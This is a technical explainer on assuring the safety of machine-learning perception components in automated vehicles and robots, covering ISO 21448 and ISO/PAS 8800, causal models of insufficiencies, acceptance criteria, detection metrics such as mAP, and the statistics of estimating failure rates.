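# Safety assurance of machine-learning components in robots and automated vehicles

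## What the assurance of an ML component has to show

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence others can check, that a system does not expose anyone to unreasonable risk. In robots and automated vehicles, it now extends to machine-learning (ML) components, which engineers train from examples instead of programming by hand. One example is the software that detects people in a camera image. An ML component consists of the trained model and the processing before and after it. Training never removes all of a component's errors, so assurance has to show that the errors left are rare enough, and that the system catches enough of them in use, for the remaining risk to be acceptable.

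A pedestrian detector in a car can miss a woman pushing a bicycle across the road even when the camera and processor work and the software carries out exactly the calculation that came out of training. A code review would find no mistake. The detector fails because its training images held many people walking and many people riding, but hardly anyone on foot beside a bicycle. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020), Picardi, Paterson and colleagues used a similar case to show how a requirement on the system leads to a requirement on the data. If the system must recognise pedestrians pushing bicycles, the training set must contain enough of them, and someone has to check that it does.

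### Why functional safety does not cover the missed pedestrian

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) summarises IEC 61508 as the basic functional safety standard for all kinds of industry, with a safety lifecycle and a probabilistic treatment of failure. ISO 26262 is its counterpart for road vehicles, and industrial robots must also meet machinery standards. Functional safety here means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) points out that engineers typically take "malfunctioning" to mean random hardware faults and systematic errors in the system, hardware or software. For example, a memory cell may flip its value, or a programmer may miss a division by zero. Engineers usually guard against such faults with redundant channels, self-tests, coding rules and reviews.

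All of that still applies to the computer that runs the detector. If a memory fault corrupts the detector's stored parameters and this causes the car to miss the woman, ISO 26262 covers the case. In the original case the parameters are intact but bad for recognising a person with a bicycle, and checking the code against rules about pointers or division won't reveal that.

The older standards are hard to apply to an ML component because its required behaviour cannot be fully specified. The definition of failure that Mariani gives includes "operation of a functional unit in any way other than as required", which would seem to cover a missed pedestrian. For a conventional function, engineers write down the correct behaviour and test against it. Nobody can write down the correct output for every possible street scene, so the training data stand in for the specification. Burton shows how much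 the instruction "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open: what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the detector must find one, how much of the body may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Even a careful answer to all of these allows the detector some errors, so a single wrong output breaks no requirement and the developer has to argue about error rates.

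ISO 21448 supplies the missing category. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies or reasonably foreseeable misuse. A functional insufficiency, or insufficiency for short, is a weakness in the specification or performance of a function that can lead to unsafe behaviour although nothing has broken, as in the bicycle case. ISO 21448 also requires the developer to quantify each safety goal. An acceptance criterion states the level of risk, or the resulting probability of correct behaviour, that counts as safe enough. Validation targets are measurable values that, when met, support the argument that the system meets the criterion.

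A developer of a pedestrian detector needs both kinds of work, because either a hardware fault or an insufficiency can make the detector miss the same pedestrian. ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings through sensors and algorithms. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which is covered by ISO/PAS 8800 but not by ISO 21448.

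### From a gap in the data to an injury

All this builds on a dependability model that Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr published in 2004. In the model, a fault puts the system into an erroneous state, which causes the system to fail at its purpose. Engineers can therefore lower the risk by removing the causes of faults or by keeping faults from turning into dangerous states. Burton applied this model to ML, with insufficiencies in place of faults.

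The chain starts with a cause, which for the missed woman is a gap in the training data. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), states that if the training data leave out important cases, the resulting model is incorrect. Adding more common cases may make the model worse, since their repetition pulls it away from rare but real ones. Burton adds three other causes. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the task. The surroundings may contain things that nobody knew to include, which Burton calls ontological uncertainty. Or the world may change after training so that the data no longer match it, as when a new kind of electric scooter becomes common.

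The cause leaves an insufficiency in the model, here a weak ability to recognise a person whose outline merges with a bicycle frame. The insufficiency is present on every journey but usually has no effect. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the input or surroundings that turns an insufficiency into an error. How often this happens depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the makers intend the system to operate. A car that drives itself only on motorways will rarely meet a person with a bicycle, while one that does so in a university town will meet dozens a day, so the same model could be acceptable in the first car and unacceptable in the second.

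An error is a wrong output of the trained model. Missing an object that is present is a false negative, and reporting one that is absent is a false positive. An error becomes a failure when it gets past the component's own checks and can cause an unsafe action. Many errors never become failures. For example, a detector processes a stream of images, and if it finds a person in the images before and after a miss, later processing can fill the gap. A long run of misses is harder to fill. This definition of failure is narrower than the one in IEC 61508. The difference matters when comparing documents, because the "error rate" and "failure rate" of the same detector can differ by a large factor.

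Whether a failure causes harm depends on factors outside the ML component, such as the car's speed, its distance from the person at risk, whether a second sensor triggers the brakes, and whether a driver is paying attention. ISO therefore leaves hazard and risk analysis out of ISO/PAS 8800 and treats it as work on the whole vehicle.

The chain shows where a safety measure can act. A design-time measure is a change made before release, such as collecting images of people with bicycles or choosing a different model. It acts at the start of the chain by making insufficiencies rarer or smaller. An operation-time measure is a mechanism or restriction that acts during use to stop an error from becoming harmful. Inside the component, it acts between error and failure, for instance by checking the camera's result against radar. Burton's example of a measure outside the component is a lower speed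 in certain weather, which can make some errors less frequent and less serious.

Later checks can catch false positives more easily than false negatives, so avoiding false negatives depends more on training and design. If an object appears in one image and vanishes in the next, it was probably never there. A false negative leaves no object to examine, so a check needs some other source of information. Burton allows that for some kinds of false negative no effective operation-time measure may exist, in which case developers have to rely entirely on training and design. They can tune the model to miss fewer people and accept more false alarms, provided that later checks can filter the false alarms out.

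### Four categories of evidence

An assurance argument is a structured, checkable case that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. Burton sorts the evidence for an ML component into four categories, each relevant to a different part of that argument.

| Category | What the developer has to show | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct measurement | How often the whole ML component violates its safety requirements on a representative sample of inputs | Failures |
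| 2. Evaluation of insufficiencies | How the model's errors spread over different inputs, and how the model copes with known triggering conditions and small disturbances | Insufficiencies, triggering conditions and errors |
| 3. Operation-time measures | What share of each class of errors the checks catch in use (the diagnostic coverage) | The step from error to failure |
| 4. Design-time measures | Why the data, the type of model and the architecture suit the task, and how far each change reduced the errors | Causes |

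Assuring a detector requires evidence about its internal workings as well as test results. Errors cluster around triggering conditions, and even a huge test set can contain very few examples of a given condition, such as a woman with a bicycle. Nobody knows the true frequency of every kind of scene on the road either, so a measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use. The lower the failure rate a developer wants to claim, the more exact the estimate has to be.

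Evidence of the second category helps by showing where the errors lie and what they have in common. However, a model's high score on a property such as resistance to image noise is weak evidence of safety if noise is not among the things that make the detector miss people. Burton therefore asks for an argument that the measured property correlates with the failures that matter. Machine-learning researchers publish many such scores, and an assessor should require this argument for each one.

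The categories depend on one another. Suppose, for example, that a model misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and that a radar check catches 90 percent of the misses. The component then fails once in 10,000 pedestrians, but only if the 90 percent holds for the misses that the model actually makes. If they cluster in heavy rain and the radar check also does badly in heavy rain, the failure rate may be much higher, and only an analysis of the errors will reveal it. Burton therefore wants the developer to justify the coverage separately for each class of error.

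Even with evidence from all four categories, the claim still has to be inferred. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and describes the task of assurance as making the leap as small as possible.

### How the framework took shape

In 2017 Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann recommended writing the safety requirements of an ML component for highly automated driving as a contract. The contract lists assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the system, and the guarantees that the component must fulfil whenever those assumptions hold. A contract for the pedestrian detector might assume a clean camera and a pedestrian within a certain range, and guarantee a detection within a certain number of images. Contracts suit ML because a guarantee can allow a limited number of errors. Nobody can prove that the component fulfils its contract for every possible input, so the developer has to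 infer this from evidence.

Picardi and colleagues at the University of York drew up reusable templates for the safety argument, which set out the claims a developer has to make, and a process that produces the evidence during development. Their top claim is deliberately limited to whether the model satisfies the safety requirements that follow from the wider system, which a high accuracy score does not establish by itself. They also prefer to keep the people who assure the component separate from the people who build it. In 2021 York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the first guidance from the research programme described in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Foundational research pillars*. York has since made AMLAS one of three foundations of the BIG Argument, a safety argument for whole AI systems, which is the subject of the Lloyd's Register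 Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*.

Burton saw a gap between safety engineering and machine-learning research. Safety engineers had described processes and argument structures without detailed criteria for the evidence. Machine-learning researchers had improved one metric after another, but it was unclear whether the improvements would ever be enough for acceptable safety. The causal model and the four categories are an attempt to connect the two fields. Burton argues for them without experimental evidence. Burton's example, a table that traces a pedestrian detector's errors to causes and countermeasures, leaves the developer to set the decisive thresholds.

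Burton also urged the committees then working on ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 to refer to a causal model, and ISO included one in ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. The document adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies, and adds a lifecycle for AI safety and guidance on evidence. It doesn't list in detail the properties that a safe product must have, because ISO considers the applications too varied and the technology too fast-changing. Instead, it concentrates on principles that each project uses to make its own argument. An assessor therefore learns rather little from a manufacturer's statement that it followed ISO/PAS 8800 without reading that argument. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, is a useful companion that works through much of the lifecycle for an object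 detector.

### Where the documents stand in October 2026

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is still the edition to use, although ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. ISO has abandoned two preliminary projects for a new specification and plans a series of International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to cover the vocabulary and concepts, and *Part 2* the general requirements and the lifecycle. Later parts may cover particular methods such as machine learning. Parts 1 and 2 are newly registered projects without a published draft, so their terms may still change.

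The published document for industry in general, including robotics, is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), which remains current. As a technical report, it imposes no requirements. BSI published a proposal for comment that would go further, on the grounds that the general functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology.

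ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to set the requirements. It began as a single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, but the committee deleted that project in May 2024 and split the work into three parts. In February 2025 DIN, the German standards body, began its own projects for Part 1, the requirements (described in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*), and Part 2, the guidance. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, the examples (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*), closed in April 2026. Until the series is published, a robot maker can use the older functional safety standards and an advisory report, but must justify most choices about the ML component case by case.

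### The order of the work

The developer first sets the acceptance criterion and derives measurable targets for the ML component from it. The developer then tests how often the component errs and estimates the uncertainty of that rate. Causal analysis traces the errors back to insufficiencies and their causes, and forward to possible harm, so that the developer can choose measures. Design-time measures reduce the causes before release, operation-time measures contain the errors that remain, and new measurements show whether the two together are enough. The developer repeats these steps until they are, then combines the evidence into an assurance argument, releases the system and monitors it in use. New triggering conditions will appear during use and require another round. Burton expects that for many applications no number of rounds will produce a convincing argument unless the developer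 also reduces the demands on the component, by narrowing the situations in which it operates or by accepting that the function will sometimes be unavailable.

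## Setting the acceptance criterion and deriving targets for the ML component

Work on an ML component starts with deciding how much harm the whole vehicle or machine may cause, usually expressed as a number of injuries per hour or per kilometre. The developer then has to convert that figure into something that a test on images can measure. Every step of the derivation rests on assumptions, and a wrong one can change the final target by a factor of a thousand or more.

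### Choosing a tolerable risk

ISO 21448 lists four principles for deriving an acceptance criterion and permits others. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that each principle needs a benchmark and its own kind of data.

| Principle | What it demands | What the developer needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
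| ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) | Reduce the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth | An assessment of which further measures are feasible | The level above which no cost can excuse the risk |
| GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") | Be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing system | The criteria or accident record of that system | What to do if no comparable system exists |
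| MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) | Add very little to the risk of death that people already face | Death statistics | How many such systems one person encounters |
| Positive risk balance | Prevent more harm than the system causes | Estimates of the harm prevented and the harm added | Who gains and who bears the new harm |

MEM comes closest to providing a ready-made number. Railway engineers usually start from the death rate of young people, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and let one technical system add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year. For someone who spends 1,000 hours a year beside a machine, the limit is one death per 100 million hours. ALARP provides no number. A developer who has done everything practicable may still have a detector that is too dangerous to use, so ALARP needs a fixed upper limit on risk from another source.

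Positive risk balance and GAMAB compare totals, and a total can improve while some people become worse off. In an invented example, human drivers in a region kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, while automated cars would kill 40 occupants and 45 pedestrians. Deaths fall from 100 to 85, so the balance is positive, but the risk to pedestrians rises by half. Betschinske and colleagues call the average risk to society macroscopic and the risk in a single scenario microscopic, and hold that a developer must consider both. ISO 21448, as quoted by Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, requires that, besides meeting the criterion, there be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". Reporting only an average does not address that condition.

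ISO 21448 gives an example of deriving a numerical limit from a benchmark. An automatic emergency braking system can brake for an obstacle that isn't there, and the car behind may then hit the braking vehicle. The example allows the system to brake by mistake no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions. With assumed figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, the limit is one mistaken braking in 2 million kilometres. ISO 21448 suggests using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes the limit stricter, and a developer can add a safety factor. Betschinske and colleagues find the benchmark cautious in that many mistaken brakings injure nobody, but lax in that the system won't prevent all the collisions the comparison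 assumes it will.

ISO 21448 is less clear about requiring numerical criteria than Burton's account suggests. Putze and colleagues concluded that the published standard's binding clauses also allow qualitative criteria, although nearly all its examples are quantitative. Civil aviation's safety process is firmer, with a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A carmaker has more room to choose, so an assessor should ask for the reasons behind the choice as well as the number.

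### The safety contract

For the ML component itself, the developer needs a condition on its outputs. Burton turns the contract of assumptions and guarantees into a formula:

for every input i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, Mₛ(i))

Here, I is the set of all possible inputs, and i is one of them, such as a short sequence of images. A(i) is true if the input meets the assumptions. Mₛ(i) is the output that the ML component, including its own checks, produces for i, and G(i, Mₛ(i)) is true if this output meets the guarantees. The arrow means "implies". In Burton's pedestrian example, the guarantee is that in any sequence of N images (the developer chooses N), the component detects each pedestrian within the critical range reliably enough, and with a small enough position error, to avoid a collision.

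Since no trained model will keep the contract for every input, Burton restates it as a probability:

(sum of P(i) over inputs where A(i) and G(i, Mₛ(i)) hold) ÷ (sum of P(i) over inputs where A(i) holds) ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of meeting input i in the ODD, and the P(i) sum to 1. The left side is the probability that the component keeps its guarantees, given that the assumptions hold. The acceptance criterion, AC, is the lowest value of this probability that counts as safe enough. If AC is 0.999, the component may fail on at most one input in 1,000, weighted by how likely each input is.

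The unit of AC depends on what the developer counts as an input, i. If i is a single image, an AC of 0.999 allows the component to fail on one image in 1,000. If i is a whole encounter with a pedestrian, the same AC allows it to miss one pedestrian in 1,000, which is a very different level of safety. A specification that gives AC is therefore incomplete unless it also defines i.

The ratio depends on the assumptions A as well as on the model, because inputs that violate A are excluded from both sums. A developer can therefore raise the ratio without changing the model by adding "no heavy rain" to the assumptions. This is legitimate only if something else keeps the car safe in heavy rain. Burton asks for a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and continue to hold in operation.

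The ratio is also an average, so it has the same weakness as a positive risk balance. If wheelchair users appear in fewer than one input in 1,000, a component can miss them all and still reach 0.999. Burton proposes guarantees that limit the distribution of failures as well as their number, for instance by capping consecutive errors or requiring equal error rates across classes of input. A detector of people seems to need at least one such limit.

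### From injuries per hour to misses per pedestrian

An acceptance criterion in injuries per hour and an AC per encounter are connected by a simple product:

harm per hour = demands per hour × probability of a miss per demand × probability that a miss causes harm

A demand is an occasion on which safety depends on the component, such as a pedestrian stepping into the car's path. A miss here is a failure of the whole component, after its own checks. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, ISO 21448 splits the last factor into three: exposure (whether the miss can hurt somebody in that situation), controllability (whether anyone or anything can still avert the harm), and severity (how bad the injury is).

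The following numbers are assumptions for illustration. The acceptance criterion allows one serious injury from a missed pedestrian in 10 million hours of driving. A pedestrian enters the car's path twice an hour. After one miss in five, the pedestrian is still there when the car arrives. One in ten of those cases ends in a collision because the driver, the pedestrian and the other sensors all fail to prevent it, and half the collisions cause a serious injury. The probability that a miss causes a serious injury is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. Dividing the allowed rate of 0.0000001 injuries per hour by 2 × 0.01 gives 0.000005, so the component may miss five pedestrians in a million, and AC per encounter is 0.999995. If nobody is at the wheel and half of those cases end in a collision instead of one in ten, the limit tightens to one miss in a million.

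Testing the model on separate images requires converting the limit per encounter into a limit per image, the step where derivations most easily go wrong. Suppose the component fails an encounter only if the model misses the pedestrian in ten images in a row. If the misses were independent, the model could miss the pedestrian in 29 percent of images and still meet the limit, because 0.29 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.000004. If instead the model misses a pedestrian in every image whenever it misses them in one, the limit per image is the same as the limit per encounter, five in a million. The same vehicle-level criterion can therefore give per-image targets that differ by a factor of more than 50,000, depending on how the errors cluster. If just one pedestrian in 10,000 carries something that makes the model fail in all ten images, the component exceeds its limit twentyfold, even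 if the model detects everyone else.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, shows how easy it is to mix up units. Their detector for a robot's work area missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people marked in the test images, about 25 percent. They reason that nine images in a row are enough, since 0.2518 to the ninth power is below 0.00001. However, 0.00001 is their limit on dangerous failures per hour, taken from machinery standards, while the product is the probability of missing a person in all nine images of a sequence. If people entered the area 20 times an hour, and each entry gave the detector one such sequence, there would be about 0.00008 dangerous failures per hour, eight times the limit. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that the calculation works only if the misses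 are independent. Their examples of a person bending to tie a shoe and another hidden behind a box suggest that they are not.

### When average factors give the wrong answer

Putze and colleagues raise three objections to how ISO 21448 multiplies these factors. First, each factor should be conditional on everything that precedes it in the chain, so the probability of a severe injury has to be the probability given this particular behaviour in this particular situation. Second, several behaviours can lead to the same harm, and the developer has to add up their contributions. Third, the standard's example treats the factors as known from field data, although they may depend on the automated system itself. For example, a car that prefers motorways will follow more lorries than one that doesn't, and will meet more of the ice that falls off them.

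Their replacement is a sum over every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

P(H) ≤ sum of P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given B and T) × P(H given E, B and T)

The sum is an upper bound because it counts overlapping cases more than once. It covers only identified combinations, so it leaves out unknown triggering conditions, which may still injure people.

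Dividing the pedestrian example's two encounters an hour into day and night, again with invented figures, shows that the objection about conditions matters in practice.

| | Day | Night | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands per hour | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Misses per million demands | 1 | 41 | 5 |
| Probability that a miss would cause harm | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| Serious injuries per 10 million hours | 0.09 | 4.51 | 4.6 |

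The averages in the last column are the same as those in the earlier calculation, which gave one serious injury in 10 million hours. The true figure is 4.6, because misses concentrate at night, when a miss is also more likely to end in an injury. The average of 0.01 over all encounters is therefore far too low for the encounters in which the component fails. A developer can avoid this mistake by calculating the product separately for each important condition and adding the results.

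### The stop-sign case: from the vehicle to the model

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) derives a target for a model that finds traffic signs in camera images for an automated vehicle. Safety analysis of the vehicle first gives a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, for which Hawkins gives no figure. Dividing it by the number of stop signs the vehicle is expected to pass in 1,000 miles gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. This is the same as the conversion from hours to demands, except that it starts from miles.

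The camera supplies many frames of each sign, and a later decision component uses them together. The system architect therefore specifies how many frames must show a detection for the vehicle to respond safely. The distance comes from the car's top speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road, with enough room to stop without braking hard. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

- The component correctly detects stop signs on the planned path, in the right location, in 95 percent of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres.
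- Where there is no stop sign, the component must not detect one, with a probability above 99 percent per frame.
- The component places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 95 percent requirement applies to frames, so it does not yet limit the number of missed signs. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 58 frames at an assumed ten frames a second. A component that misses two scattered frames per sign meets the requirement, and the decision component can easily compensate for the gaps. But a component that misses one sign in 20 entirely and detects the rest in every frame also meets it. On a route with 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, that car would run ten of them. The requirement should apply to each sign, for instance by setting a minimum number of detections before the last point at which the car can stop comfortably.

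The requirement on false detections has a similar gap. One false detection in 100 frames means one every ten seconds at the same frame rate. That may be harmless if the decision component filters out isolated detections, but the system's safety then depends on that filter, so the requirements need to include it.

### What a mean average precision of 0.90 allows

Hawkins next replaces the three requirements with one for the model, which must detect stop signs with a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

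A detector draws boxes on an image and gives each a label and a confidence score. Evaluators compare each box with the one a person drew around the real sign. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no overlap. A box counts as correct if its IoU exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5. Evaluators then lower the confidence cut-off step by step, calculating the precision (the share of accepted boxes that are correct) and the recall (the share of real signs found) at each step. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision is the mean of this value over the object classes and, in some benchmarks, over several IoU limits.

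A detector can have an average precision of 0.90 without detecting the sign in 95 percent of frames. If a detector finds the sign in 90 percent of frames and never raises a false alarm, its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, where the curve ends, so the area under the curve is exactly 0.90. The detector passes, although it misses twice as many frames as the safety requirement permits. Since precision never exceeds 1, an average precision of 0.95 would at least prove that some confidence cut-off reaches a recall of 95 percent. But the car runs at one fixed cut-off, and average precision is calculated across all of them. A detector with an excellent score can still miss many signs if the developer sets a strict cut-off to suppress false alarms.

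The score is also a poor substitute for the other two requirements. Precision depends on the mix of test images. If nearly every image contains a stop sign, the detector has few opportunities for a false alarm, but most frames on a real road contain no stop sign. If the system estimates distance from the size of the box, a box that is 20 percent too small in width and height makes a sign at 80 metres appear to be 100 metres away. That box still has an IoU of 0.64 and passes the usual limit, although the 20-metre position error far exceeds the permitted 1.2 metres.

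Hawkins asks the developer to justify the threshold by showing that a box too poor for the mAP requirement also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. For safety, the developer has to show the reverse, that a box breaking the 1.2-metre limit never counts as correct. The box in the example above would be a counterexample.

Averaging over classes would make the problem worse. If the 0.90 were a mean over all 43 sign classes in Hawkins's data, a detector could score zero on stop signs and still pass, provided it averaged a little over 0.92 on the other 42. Hawkins avoids this by applying the requirement to stop signs alone. Whether the requirement applies to a single class or to an average is worth checking in any specification that cites mAP.

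Kurzidem and colleagues also consider mAP unsuitable for judging safety, because a high value can hide systematic errors, and they prefer absolute numbers of false negatives and false positives. Burton objects that general scores built on precision and recall ignore the different consequences of the two kinds of error. mAP is still reasonable for comparing candidate models during training, where Hawkins also uses it. For release targets, the developer would do better to keep the requirements separate and measure each at the cut-off the car will use: signs missed altogether, the longest run of missed frames, false detections per hour of ordinary driving, and position error in metres.

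### Fixed targets or negotiable ones

Hawkins derives the model's target from the top down, starting with the vehicle's needs. Kurzidem and colleagues doubt that those needs can determine the target. They began with the requirement that their robot be unlikely to collide forcefully with a person, and found it "impossible to derive definite safety requirements" for the model's performance. Nobody knows at the start which errors the model will make, how they will cluster or how many of them later checks can catch. They advise starting with an incomplete specification and refining it in every round. If the model cannot meet a requirement and no other measure compensates, the developer must renegotiate the requirement with those responsible for the use case.

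The positions are closer than they look, because Hawkins also expects several rounds and mentions a renegotiation after which the vehicle operates only up to a certain level of fog. The earlier calculations also support Kurzidem and colleagues on the main point, since a per-image target that could lie anywhere between 29 percent and five in a million is of little use until someone has studied the errors. But a top-down derivation is still necessary, because without it a developer cannot tell whether the model's latest error rate is good or bad.

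The risk in renegotiation is that the developer lowers the target to whatever the model already achieves. To prevent this, the acceptance criterion for harm stays fixed, and a developer who loosens one factor in the product of demands, misses and harm must tighten another to match. Suppose the model in the pedestrian example levels off at 50 misses per million instead of five. The developer could restrict the car to roads where pedestrians enter its path a tenth as often, lower its speed until a miss is a tenth as likely to cause harm, or add a check that catches 90 percent of the misses. Each would restore the original figure of one serious injury in 10 million hours, if the evidence supports the claimed reduction in the conditions where the model fails. Raising the permitted number of injuries would be a new decision about tolerable risk, and it would need the same justification, from the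 same people, as the original decision.

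## Measuring the error rate and its uncertainty

The developer now has a target, for instance five missed pedestrians in a million encounters, and must check whether the component meets it. The basic method is to run the component on inputs for which people have recorded the correct answer and count the failures. The result is an estimate that varies by chance from one test set to the next, and it can be badly wrong if the test inputs differ from those the component meets in use or the recorded answers contain mistakes.

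### The measured failure rate

Burton defines the measured failure rate λ as a simple share:

λ = (number of test inputs where A(i) holds but G(i, Mₛ(i)) does not) ÷ (number of test inputs where A(i) holds)

A(i) and G(i, Mₛ(i)) are the assumptions and guarantees of the safety contract. The component passes if 1 − λ is at least the acceptance criterion, AC. The formula no longer includes P(i), the probability of meeting each input in the ODD, because nobody knows it for anything as varied as road traffic. Instead, every test input has equal weight, so λ matches the failure rate in use only if the test set contains each kind of input about as often as the system will meet it.

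Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 0.1 percent of daytime images and 2 percent of night images, and the developer tests it on 20,000 images, 5 percent of them taken at night.

| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Errors | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 2% | 0.195% |
| Share of use | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The measured error rate is 39 in 20,000, or 0.195 percent. If 20 percent of use is at night, with error rates of 0.1 percent by day and 2 percent at night, the real rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.48 percent, about two and a half times as high. Both calculations use the same detector and test images, but they weight day and night differently.

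Reweighting, used in the second calculation, weights the error rate in each condition by that condition's share of use. This corrects the estimate but leaves it uncertain. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated tests. For the plain rate, the interval is narrow, from about 0.14 to 0.27 percent, but excludes the true rate of 0.48 percent. For the reweighted rate, it runs from about 0.3 to 0.7 percent. It is wider because the reweighted rate rests mainly on 20 errors in 1,000 night images, too few to measure the night error rate precisely.

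Both intervals assume that the images are independent, and images from one drive rarely are. If the 20,000 images came from 2,000 sequences of ten, and errors within a sequence had a correlation of 0.5, the set would carry about as much information as 3,600 independent images. The intervals would then be more than twice as wide. Counting encounters instead of images avoids much of this problem and also matches the unit used in the safety target.

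*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls the difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate the "assurance gap". Another cause of this gap, according to the paper, is that tests often cannot check the guarantee itself, such as avoiding a collision, so the developer measures a property like recall and assumes that the two are correlated. The stop-sign requirement of 95 percent of frames showed how that assumption can fail.

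### A person detector in fog

The error rates of real detectors vary between conditions as much as the invented detector's does. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) trained a current object detector on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, and grouped the people in the 10,000 validation images by weather and time of day.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Recall |
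|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

A safety argument that cites only the 65 percent hides the fog result, and the large sample behind that figure makes it look reliable. Herd and colleagues treat the fog case mainly as a gap in the evidence that calls for more tests or a restriction on use. But the 22 people already support the stronger conclusion that the detector's recall in fog is below 65 percent. If its true recall in fog were 65 percent, it would find five or fewer of 22 people far less than once in 1,000 tries, provided the 22 are independent. Several of them may be in the same image, so an assessor would want to check for independence before drawing that conclusion.

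CUBICS updates such a table with field data. The component can run in shadow mode, processing real inputs while its outputs control nothing. The developer divides the ODD into situations, records successes and failures separately for each, and weights the results by how often each situation occurs. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits the observation by probability. If there is an 80 percent chance that it was raining, a miss adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather.

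In the experiment, the weighted recall for people was 65.32 percent, the same as the unweighted recall. This is expected if the weights come from the same images as the counts, since reweighting changes the estimate only when the weights come from another source, such as fleet records. The stated uncertainty of the weighted result was about 21 times as large because it includes the uncertainty about rare situations, which pooling averages away.

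The situation labels also have to be right. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some of the clear-day results into other situations and found that this distorted the results most for situations with little data. By their counts, mislabelling just 1 percent of the people seen on clear days as people in fog would raise the measured recall in fog from 23 to about 51 percent.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Dozens of conditions combine into more situations than anyone can collect data for. Errors may cluster within a situation, for instance around people in dark clothing at night. Old results count as much as new ones, even after the detector's performance has drifted. The count also treats every miss alike, although missing a distant, half-hidden person matters less than missing someone close by in plain view. The 65 percent is therefore a model's recall on everyone marked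 in the images, and it doesn't measure how often a component with its own checks would fail dangerously.

### When a test finds no failures

Following Burton's rule that a lower target needs a more exact estimate takes a lot of data. The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the developer has seen, and about 100 are needed to estimate the rate to within 20 percent. For a component that fails on five encounters in a million, that means 20 million encounters. Developers therefore usually try to show only that the rate is below a limit.

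The easiest case to calculate is a test without any failures. If the component fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer looks for the largest p that could still plausibly produce a clean result. At 95 percent confidence, this is the value at which a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

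(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can claim a failure rate below about 0.1 percent. To claim a rate below about five in a million, the developer needs 600,000 encounters without a failure. A hundred cars, each driving eight hours a day and averaging two encounters an hour, would need just over a year to collect them.

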